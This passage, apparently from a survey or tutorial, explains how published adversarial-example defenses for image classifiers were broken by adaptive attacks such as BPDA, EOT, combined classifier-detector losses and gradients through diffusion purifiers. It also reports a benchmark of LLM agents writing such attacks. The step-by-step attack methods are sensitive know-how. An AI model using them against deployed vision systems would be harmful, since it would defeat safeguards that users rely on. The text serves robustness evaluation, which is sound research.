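A developer who chose between these two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the one about half as robust. Li and colleagues call a run unstable if the network's accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. With β = 3 and the default settings, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with β = 1, and none with β = 6. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable with β = 1 and none with the higher values.

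In the unstable networks the loss surface is jagged, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Li and colleagues measure this by asking how much further PGD could still raise the loss after its last step, if the surface were flat from there on. For an L-infinity budget, with final perturbation δ and gradient g, the answer is

ε · ‖g‖₁ − δ · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The result is zero if every entry with a nonzero gradient has already moved by the full budget in the right direction. A large value means that PGD stopped before it had settled. The measure is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so it will miss the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can cause.

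AutoAttack catches the unstable runs, mainly because it includes Square Attack. The 10.42% robust accuracy it measured may still be too high, because Square Attack was run from only one start. On the k-WTA network, extra starts more than halved the measured robust accuracy.

### Imbalanced gradients

Gradients can also mislead an attack when they are neither zero nor jagged. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines attacks that maximise the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Raising the wrong logit and lowering the correct one both increase this difference, but they can require opposite changes to the image. The attack then follows whichever logit has the larger gradient, even if following the other would have succeeded.

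Suppose an image has a single entry, which the attacker may increase or decrease. A small increase lowers the correct logit by 3 and the wrong one by 1, so the attack increases the entry. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the label never changes. Decreasing the entry would have raised the wrong logit, which might have overtaken the correct one after a larger change.

The margin decomposition attack avoids this by splitting the search into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it works on only one of the two logits, switching to the other at each restart. For the remaining 80 steps, it works on the full difference between the two logits.

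The attack showed that PGD had greatly overstated the accuracy of some defenses. One CIFAR-10 defense had 73.05% accuracy under PGD but 45.07% under the new attack, and another fell from 69.35% to 42.16%. Both used label smoothing, which trains the network to give less certain answers. Ma and colleagues confirmed its effect on a network without adversarial training. Label smoothing raised that network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but the new attack still reduced it to 0%.

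The full AutoAttack suite was much less affected. It had already reduced the accuracy of those two defenses to 36.46% and 36.65%. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its attacks with their own, accuracy changed by 0.05 points or less on 12 of 17 models, and by at most 0.40 points on the others. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a good reason to distrust results from PGD alone, but they have little effect on AutoAttack results.

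### Dummy classes

Defenses that change the meaning of the network's outputs have caused much larger errors. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives each real class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During training, attacked images that are too hard to place in their real class can go to its dummy partner. When the network is in use, the defense converts every dummy label back to the real one, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat". This is meant to make the network robust while losing less clean accuracy.

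A standard attack tries to raise some other logit above the correct one, and the dummy logit is the easiest to raise. Suppose the attack changes the logits for "cat", "dog" and "dummy cat" from 2, 1 and 0.5 to 0.5, 1 and 3. The attack has succeeded by its own criterion, because "cat" no longer has the highest logit. But the highest logit is now "dummy cat", which the defended classifier still reports as "cat".

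*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed the criterion so that a real or dummy output of some other class must score higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat". Its loss has one cross-entropy term for "cat" and one for "dummy cat", and gives more weight to whichever output is currently higher. Shifting the weights smoothly worked better than attacking only the higher output at each step. The attack also divides the logits by the gap between the top two to avoid vanishing gradients.

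| Dummy classes added to | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

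All three base methods are forms of adversarial training, and the budget is 8/255 throughout. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for the first row, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the stronger DAWA attack, but the gap is about as large. One adversarially trained network of the same basic design, a ResNet-18, scored 43.21% in the 2020 re-evaluation. The dummy classes made the first-row network look much more robust than this ResNet-18, although it was less robust.

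RobustBench's three conditions don't rule out this defense, because it has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. DAWA needed only three steps to reduce the model's accuracy below its final level under AutoAttack, so the suite failed because it optimised the wrong objective, and more computation would probably not have helped much.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which is among the leading entries on RobustBench, is harder to judge. It adds an operation to the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. The operation replaces each internal feature's value with that feature's mean if the two are within a cut-off distance of each other. If the mean is 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.05, a value of 0.43 becomes 0.40, while 0.46 stays the same.

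The idea is that these small variations contribute little to clean accuracy but let an attacker build up a larger change. When the method appeared in June 2024, it raised the leaderboard's best accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%.

The same operation could also make effective changes to an image harder for an attacker to find. The output is constant between 0.35 and 0.45, so its gradient there is zero, and it jumps at either edge. A gradient-based attack therefore gets no indication that raising the feature from 0.43 to 0.46 would change the output. A one-point gain under AutoAttack could come from real robustness, gradient masking, or both.

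Two extra attacks would help distinguish these explanations. The first is the zero-knowledge test, which uses images made by attacking the network without the added operation. The second targets the complete defense but computes gradients as if the operation left every value unchanged. If these two attacks and AutoAttack together bring accuracy back to 71.07% or lower, the measured gain has disappeared. Most of the accuracy would remain, because it comes from the underlying adversarial training.

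The defense in Wang (2026), *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a module that labels an image by its distance from a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the network's first guess, so the output can jump when that guess changes. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks alone would give "a false sense of security", and supplements AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute models, including the original classifier.

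### When AutoAttack is enough

For an adversarially trained network with no other defense, AutoAttack is usually enough to support a claim of robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The whole defense is in the weights, which AutoAttack already uses, so a tailored attack has little left to exploit. Years of further attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network support this. In 2021, the best three results on its public leaderboard were within 0.07 points of each other.

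The evaluator should also check the separate results of AutoAttack's four attacks. If Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, or if accuracy stays above zero at an L-infinity budget of 255/255, the accuracy AutoAttack reports is probably too high.

AutoAttack is not enough if the defense changes how the classifier turns outputs into labels, as dummy classes do, adds a step with flat stretches or jumps, as MeanSparse does, or breaks RobustBench's entry conditions, as randomised defenses do. In these cases, the caption should read "AutoAttack, not adapted to the defense" until someone has tried a tailored attack. A tailored attack is worth trying because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), defenses without proofs of robustness "all end up broken", with the notable exception of those based on adversarial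 training.

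## Designing an attack for a known defense

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defense. It can use everything the perfect-knowledge attacker knows. Each defense needs its own attack, but the design usually follows the same steps:

1. Write the whole defense as one function from image to final output, including any filter in front of the network and any detector behind it.
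2. Run PGD on that function. If it fails, find the part that stops it, for example by removing components one at a time.
3. Choose a loss that reaches its maximum only when the attack has succeeded against the whole defense.
4. If a step blocks the gradient, substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but keep the real step when computing outputs.
5. Add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, then score the saved images on the unmodified defense.

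An attacker can sometimes defeat a defense simply by attacking it and the network together. One defense, which blurs each image with a 3-by-3 average, corrected 80% of the low-confidence adversarial images made by an attacker unaware of it. This blur is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the network together. The mean distance to an adversarial image was no greater than without the blur.

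*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defense that compresses MNIST digits before classifying them. The defense's designers had tested it only with images made for the undefended network. An attack on the complete defense needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed without the defense.

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent and adding to it only when it fails. Each added component can introduce mistakes, and a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

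### Gradient masking and rounded pixels

PGD fails when the gradient gives no useful direction, even if adversarial images exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defense can cause this. It may contain a step with no usable derivative, behave randomly, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

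Rounding pixel values is a simple example of the first. Suppose a defense rounds each entry of an image to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so the two-entry image (0.36, 0.60) reaches the network as (0.25, 0.50). Suppose also that when the network receives entries a and b, the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's by 0.4 − 2a + b. For this image, the lead is 0.4. The attacker may change each entry of the original image by up to 0.03.

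Raising the first entry from 0.36 to 0.361 has no effect, because 0.361 still rounds to 0.25. Any tiny change to either entry also has no effect, so the gradient of the complete defense is zero and PGD stays where it started.

To get around this, the attacker rounds the image as the defense does, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and then applies that gradient to the original image as if rounding had changed nothing. The lead falls if a rises or b falls, so each step of size 0.01 raises the first entry and lowers the second:

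| | Image | After rounding | Lead of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.36, 0.60) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.4 |
| After one step | (0.37, 0.59) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.4 |
| After two steps | (0.38, 0.58) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.1 |

The first step appears to have no effect, but the second step moves the first entry past 0.375, so it rounds up to 0.50 and the label changes. The perturbation is 0.02, well within the budget.

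Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The "forward pass" computes the network's output and the "backward pass" computes the gradient. For a network f behind a preprocessing step g that changes the image only slightly, the approximation is

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f(u) at u = g(x)

The attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass. In the example, an attacker who also left out the rounding in the forward pass would compute a lead of 0.22 for the final image and conclude that the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both passes made attacks much weaker or completely ineffective.

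When a step in the defense changes its input a lot, the attacker needs a closer substitute for that step. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing gradients. BPDA usually needs more iterations than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only if the original step is almost differentiable.

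Several results in a defense's own evaluation can reveal gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy.

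Each of these signs means that the gradient attack has missed adversarial images. Finding none of them is weaker evidence that there is no masking, because Athalye and colleagues do not claim that the list covers every case.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

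| Defense | Data | Norm and budget | Masks gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | Yes | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | Yes | 5% |
| Input transformations, including rounding and JPEG | ImageNet | L2 | Yes | 0% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | Yes | 0% |
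| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.031 | Yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | Yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which redraws the image with a generative model | MNIST | L2 | Yes | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | No | 47% |
| Adversarial training with images from an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.015 | No | 15% |

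The figures are for each defense without any adversarial training its designers had added. The two L2 budgets are omitted because the paper averages the change over all pixels, so they are not comparable with ordinary L2 budgets.

The two defenses without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not lower their reported accuracy. The second was still less robust, having claimed only 16% accuracy at a distance of 0.015, where the network of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%.

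Testing a defense with an attack designed for it can still overstate its robustness, as happened with thermometer encoding. Its designers knew that ordinary PGD would not work on the encoding, so they wrote a special attack and used it for both testing and adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 0.031. Images transferred from another adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%, which suggested that the special attack was weak. BPDA lowered it to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the network had been trained against an attack that seldom found the worst images.

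### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Against a detector, the attacker has two goals, a wrong label and no alarm. Carlini and Wagner combined them by treating "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x)ᵢ, and the detector returns a single number Z_D(x), which is positive when it raises an alarm. The combined function keeps the classifier's N logits and adds

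G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ

If the largest of the classifier's logits is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector raises an alarm. Suppose an attack has moved the logits for cat, dog and truck to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, but the detector returns 0.5. The extra logit is 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, so the combined system labels the image "adversarial". If the attacker lowers the detector's output to −0.1, the extra logit is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, and the system labels the image "dog" with no alarm. The attacker can therefore try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together by running an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on G with "dog" as the target.

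The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks on the ten detectors. Without a detector it was 2.05 on MNIST.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra output class | 2.26 | Less than 5% further |
| A separate network | 2.31 | Less than 5% further |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Not tested | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Directions in which natural images hardly vary | Evaded; no distance given | Already failed the zero-knowledge test |
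| A compressed version of the image | Less than an ordinary convolutional network needs | Not tested |
| Statistics of the inner layers | Already failed the zero-knowledge test | Already failed the zero-knowledge test |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Already failed the zero-knowledge test | Already failed the zero-knowledge test |
| Likeness to training images in the last hidden layer | 3.81 | Already failed the zero-knowledge test |
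| Disagreement between random versions of the network | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times as far |
| Blurring | No increase | No result given |

The distances matter more than the success rates, because an attack with no limit on distance should nearly always succeed eventually. Two of the ten detectors substantially increased the distance needed on MNIST, where the altered digits began to look suspicious to people. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images still looked unaltered, even against the detector that increased the distance fivefold.

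Carlini and Wagner's first attack on that detector would have made it seem more robust than it is. The attack used the combined function G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Because the detector works with the network's probabilities rather than its logits, the attack could not find one weight that balanced distance against success. They then dropped G and searched for images that many fixed random versions of the network would all give the same wrong label. The detector relies on disagreement between versions, so it misses images on which they agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

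To evade the detector that compares images with training data, the attack adds a second term to the loss. This term becomes zero once the attacked image looks more typical than half of the training images. The attack first fools the classifier and then targets the detector, so each stage can use its own weight.

An attack can also imitate an unaltered image. The "Odds" detector, which checks how noise shifts the logits, had stood out when Mahmood and colleagues tested substitute attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it can detect standard attacks because PGD makes the network unusually confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label.

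They therefore picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits as the ordinary one. The detector had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, but it caught 17% of these, and a version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, the detector caught none, and every image fooled the classifier.

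### Thirteen defenses that had mostly passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Almost all had been through an adaptive test, but the researchers defeated all thirteen with well-known techniques. A common mistake in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten another defense without changing it to suit the new one.

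One of the thirteen defenses trains several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about an image. Each class has its own code, such as 0110, and the defense returns the class whose code is closest to the networks' answers. This was meant to work like an error-correcting code, so that fooling a few networks would not change the label. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% against changes of up to 0.031.

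The designers had also plotted accuracy against the budget, and concluded that the defense did not mask gradients because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and no classifier can do better than guessing.

The cause was rounding errors in the code, which spoiled the gradients. The program squeezed each network's output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts and keeping any success along the way.

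A second defense had no such fault, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. It gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. An ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The designers tested the defense with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes.

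That loss can rise without helping the attacker. If the classifier now labels the image "dog", only the dog detector can reject it, but the attack may use the allowed perturbation to raise the truck detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they replaced this loss because it was inconsistent. Their new attack picks a target class, raises that class's logit until it exceeds the others by a small margin, and then raises the score of that class's detector. They ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

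A variant without the ordinary classifier returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' loss had a worse flaw here, because it could rise when every detector's score rose equally, which doesn't change the label. Attacking with a loss that lacks this flaw reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests the search had converged.

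A group of networks trained to give diverse predictions had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The only problem with this evaluation was that the attacks failed to converge. The designers had used many attacks, but three of them were closely related and ran for only ten steps.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
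| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not improve its results, but it had still missed a few adversarial images. Finding those required a method that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the kind of attack as well as the number of steps.

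The k-WTA network keeps only the largest activations, which makes its loss surface so jagged that the gradient at a single point gives an attacker little useful information. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to estimate the surface's general slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network to 18.50%.

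### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that a network without adversarial training reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the top three models on CIFAR-10 and about 5 points above the previous best on CIFAR-100.

The defense stacks copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes. It also takes predictions from several of the network's inner layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the prediction from earlier layers as dog. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that a large error in one layer cannot determine the result.

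Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits (4, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 9), and an attacker has fooled the third layer. With a simple average, "dog" wins by 4 to about 2.7. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−8, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are 0. The median across the layers is then 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat".

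This also hides information from an attacker who follows gradients. In the example, small changes to the first or third layer leave both medians unchanged, so the gradient reflects only the second layer. As the attacker makes progress on that layer, another layer may become the median, and the useful direction changes. The random noise makes the gradient even less reliable from one step to the next.

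AutoAttack follows the defended model's gradients without first removing either obstacle. Random outputs also hinder its gradient-free attack, because they make it hard to tell whether a change to the image has helped.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* addresses the obstacles one at a time. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defense with its released code, because the more accurate models in the original paper were not public. Each accuracy below is the average of ten runs on 100 test images at 8/255.

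| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second tailored attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

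The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with simple averaging in a copy of the model. The evaluators made attack images against this copy, then tested them on the real defense. The attack transfers well because the two models share all their weights. For CIFAR-10, the fair comparison is between 61.8% and 10.9%, because the model with the reported 72% was never attacked this way. The evaluators used only 100 images, so the final figures could be off by several points, but an error of that size is far too small to support the original claim.

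When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image so that their network would assign it to a particular class, recognisable features of that class appeared, as often happens with adversarially trained networks. They took this as further support for their defense, proposing that a model with such interpretable attacks will also be robust. The tailored attack is strong evidence against this proposal, because the changes were still interpretable but the defense lost most of its robustness.

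### Can anyone standardise a tailored attack?

Results are hard to compare when an attack depends on the evaluator's ingenuity. If one defense keeps 50% accuracy under attack and another keeps 30%, the first may be more robust, or its attacker may have been less skilled. A fixed suite of attacks at least tests every defense in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can replace tailored attacks, because for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite of attacks alone, but it doesn't make the scores of tailored attacks comparable.

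If a tailored attack succeeds, anyone can check that the saved images stay within the budget and fool the defense, without knowing how the attacker found them. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. Tailored attacks are therefore most useful for correcting a robustness score downwards. The scores of two defenses after such attacks support a ranking only if both evaluators searched hard.

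Evaluators can standardise some of the checks on an attack. One test replaces the network's last layer with a new one, trained so that every test image has an adversarial image nearby. An attack that misses some of these is too weak to trust. The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this test on only 60% of images.

Tailored attacks also need checking. An early version of the attack on that defense ran in stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, which let the total change grow to ten times the limit. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defense.

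Automation may also make attacks depend less on individual skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can design attacks when working as agents that write and run code. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it can change the images within the usual L-infinity budgets so that accuracy falls below half of the clean accuracy.

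In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the real implementations used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and defeated 11 of 51 defenses, or 21%. The best agent on the simplified implementations used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and defeated 18 of 24, or 75%. Agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

Most failures on the real code came before any attack began. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to accept an image and return class scores in the required form, and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. No model defeated any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. When gradients existed but did not help the attack, the agents never found the right fix. In one case, the agent replaced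 a blocked gradient with a custom one that returned the sum of the input pixels, which is unrelated to the label.

These are early figures. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, gives 37% on real implementations and 87% on simplified ones for the strongest combination of agents. The benchmark's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have become much better at programming since then. In *Claudini*, a 2026 study, agents discovered attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers.

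An evaluator can already use such an agent as another attacker. Any adversarial image it finds within the perturbation budget counts against the defense, regardless of who or what designed the attack. If it finds none, the evaluator still needs to check whether the agent got usable gradients, chose a consistent loss and ran the search to convergence.

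## Testing defenses that use randomness or clean the image first

Some defenses give different outputs for the same image because they use randomness. Others alter each image before classifying it, often with a long computation. RobustBench excludes both kinds from its ranking, so the designers of these defenses have to choose the attack, the number of random draws and the scoring rule themselves. These choices can change the reported accuracy by 50 percentage points or more.

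Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of a defense does not know its future random draws. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) assume the attacker knows all the parameters and any optimisation the defense performs, but not the state of the random number generator. The attacker can still run a private copy of the defense as often as needed.

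Evaluators sometimes reveal the random draw to the attacker as well, to find out what makes a defense robust. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) does this for defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. It concludes that these defenses rely on randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove the perturbation. An attacker who knows the draw is stronger than the perfect-knowledge one, so these results need their own column in a table.

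### Averaging gradients over random draws

One gradient of a random defense describes one draw. If PGD follows it, the resulting image may fool the defense on that draw and fail on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random defenses. If t is the random transformation and ℓ is the loss on the transformed image, then

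∇ E[ℓ(t(x))] = E[∇ ℓ(t(x))] ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ ∇ ℓ(tₙ(x))

Here E is the average over all possible draws, and t₁ to t_N are N independent draws. At each step, the attacker runs the defense N times on the current image, computes a gradient each time and uses the average gradient to update the image.

The error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed over all draws, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. Under an L-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so the relevant quantity is how often the average has the right sign.

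| Draws averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% |

With one draw, PGD moves this pixel value almost at random. PGD can tolerate some wrong signs because it changes thousands of pixel values over many steps, but halving the error in the averaged gradient takes four times as many draws. For a gradient entry with a mean of 0.02, PGD would need 10,000 draws to get the sign right 98% of the time.

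Averaging gradients can also hide a weakness. Suppose raising a pixel value fools the defense on 60% of draws and lowering it does so on the other 40%. The gradients largely cancel, although an attacker who raised the value would succeed on most draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this a gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer*. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives the gradients from those draws more weight.

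### Nine defenses that compute at test time

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses that run an iterative computation for every image, either to alter the image or to adapt the network, and designed a separate attack for each. All results are for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 for the defense that corrects inner activations and 8/255 for the others. The time needed to classify an image is given as a multiple of the time the same network takes without the defense.

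| What the defense does for each image | Cost | Reported | Re-evaluated | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the inner activations (2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
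| Makes altered copies of the image get the same label | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one learned correction step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes the image look less suspicious to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a second network | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

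Every reported figure was too high, and four defenses made an already robust network less robust. The largest actual gain was 33.7 points, from a defense that adds noise and then removes it, but ordinary adversarial training gains more with a fraction of the computation. The 34.5% in the second row comes from a reproduction, and the defense's designers had reported about 50%.

In some of the original evaluations, researchers ran AutoAttack on the network without the defense and tested the resulting images on the defended system. This was a mistake because AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails. The network was already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. The differential-equation defense had 60.9% accuracy on these images. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, whether or not it had fooled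 the network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

The defense that raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess cannot correct a wrong guess, so it adds no robustness. But it flattens the loss, which stops attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, was 66.6% with or without the defense.

Fixing the random seed of a randomized defense shows how much of its accuracy comes from randomness. The defense that restores natural structure scored 58.4% with random draws and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so randomness accounted for about two points of its accuracy.

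### How a diffusion model cleans an image

The best-known defenses that clean images use a diffusion model, a generative network that makes pictures by gradually removing noise. Such a purifier works in three steps:

1. It adds noise, turning the image x into √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains.
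2. It denoises the result. A network trained on clean pictures estimates the noise, and the purifier removes a little of it, often adding some fresh noise. It repeats this many times.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation, and the network is then meant to restore a natural picture. With α = 0.9, for example, a change of 8/255 in one entry shrinks to 0.030, while the noise in that entry has a standard deviation of 0.316.

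This comparison of single entries makes the purifier look safer than it is. An attacker's small changes can add up across an image, while random noise partly cancels. For a linear model with 3,072 weights of equal size, the combined effect of the perturbation would be about five times the typical effect of the noise. An attacker can also target the denoising network. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attack with accurate gradients steers this network into producing an image the classifier mislabels.

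DiffPure, the best-known purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Later evaluations with better gradients found much lower robust accuracy.

### Approximate, adjoint and full gradients

Attacking a purifier means computing a gradient through every denoising round. DiffPure uses hundreds of rounds, each through a network with tens of layers. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that this makes a chain of thousands of layers. The gradient can vanish or explode along the way, and storing every intermediate value takes more memory than evaluators usually have. Evaluators have used four ways around this:

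- **BPDA** usually treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient.
- **The adjoint method** recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. It is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer rounds. The attacker computes the gradient of this shorter process directly.
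- **Checkpointing** gives the full gradient. The attacker saves only the image after each round and recomputes the rest when needed, which takes more time but much less memory.

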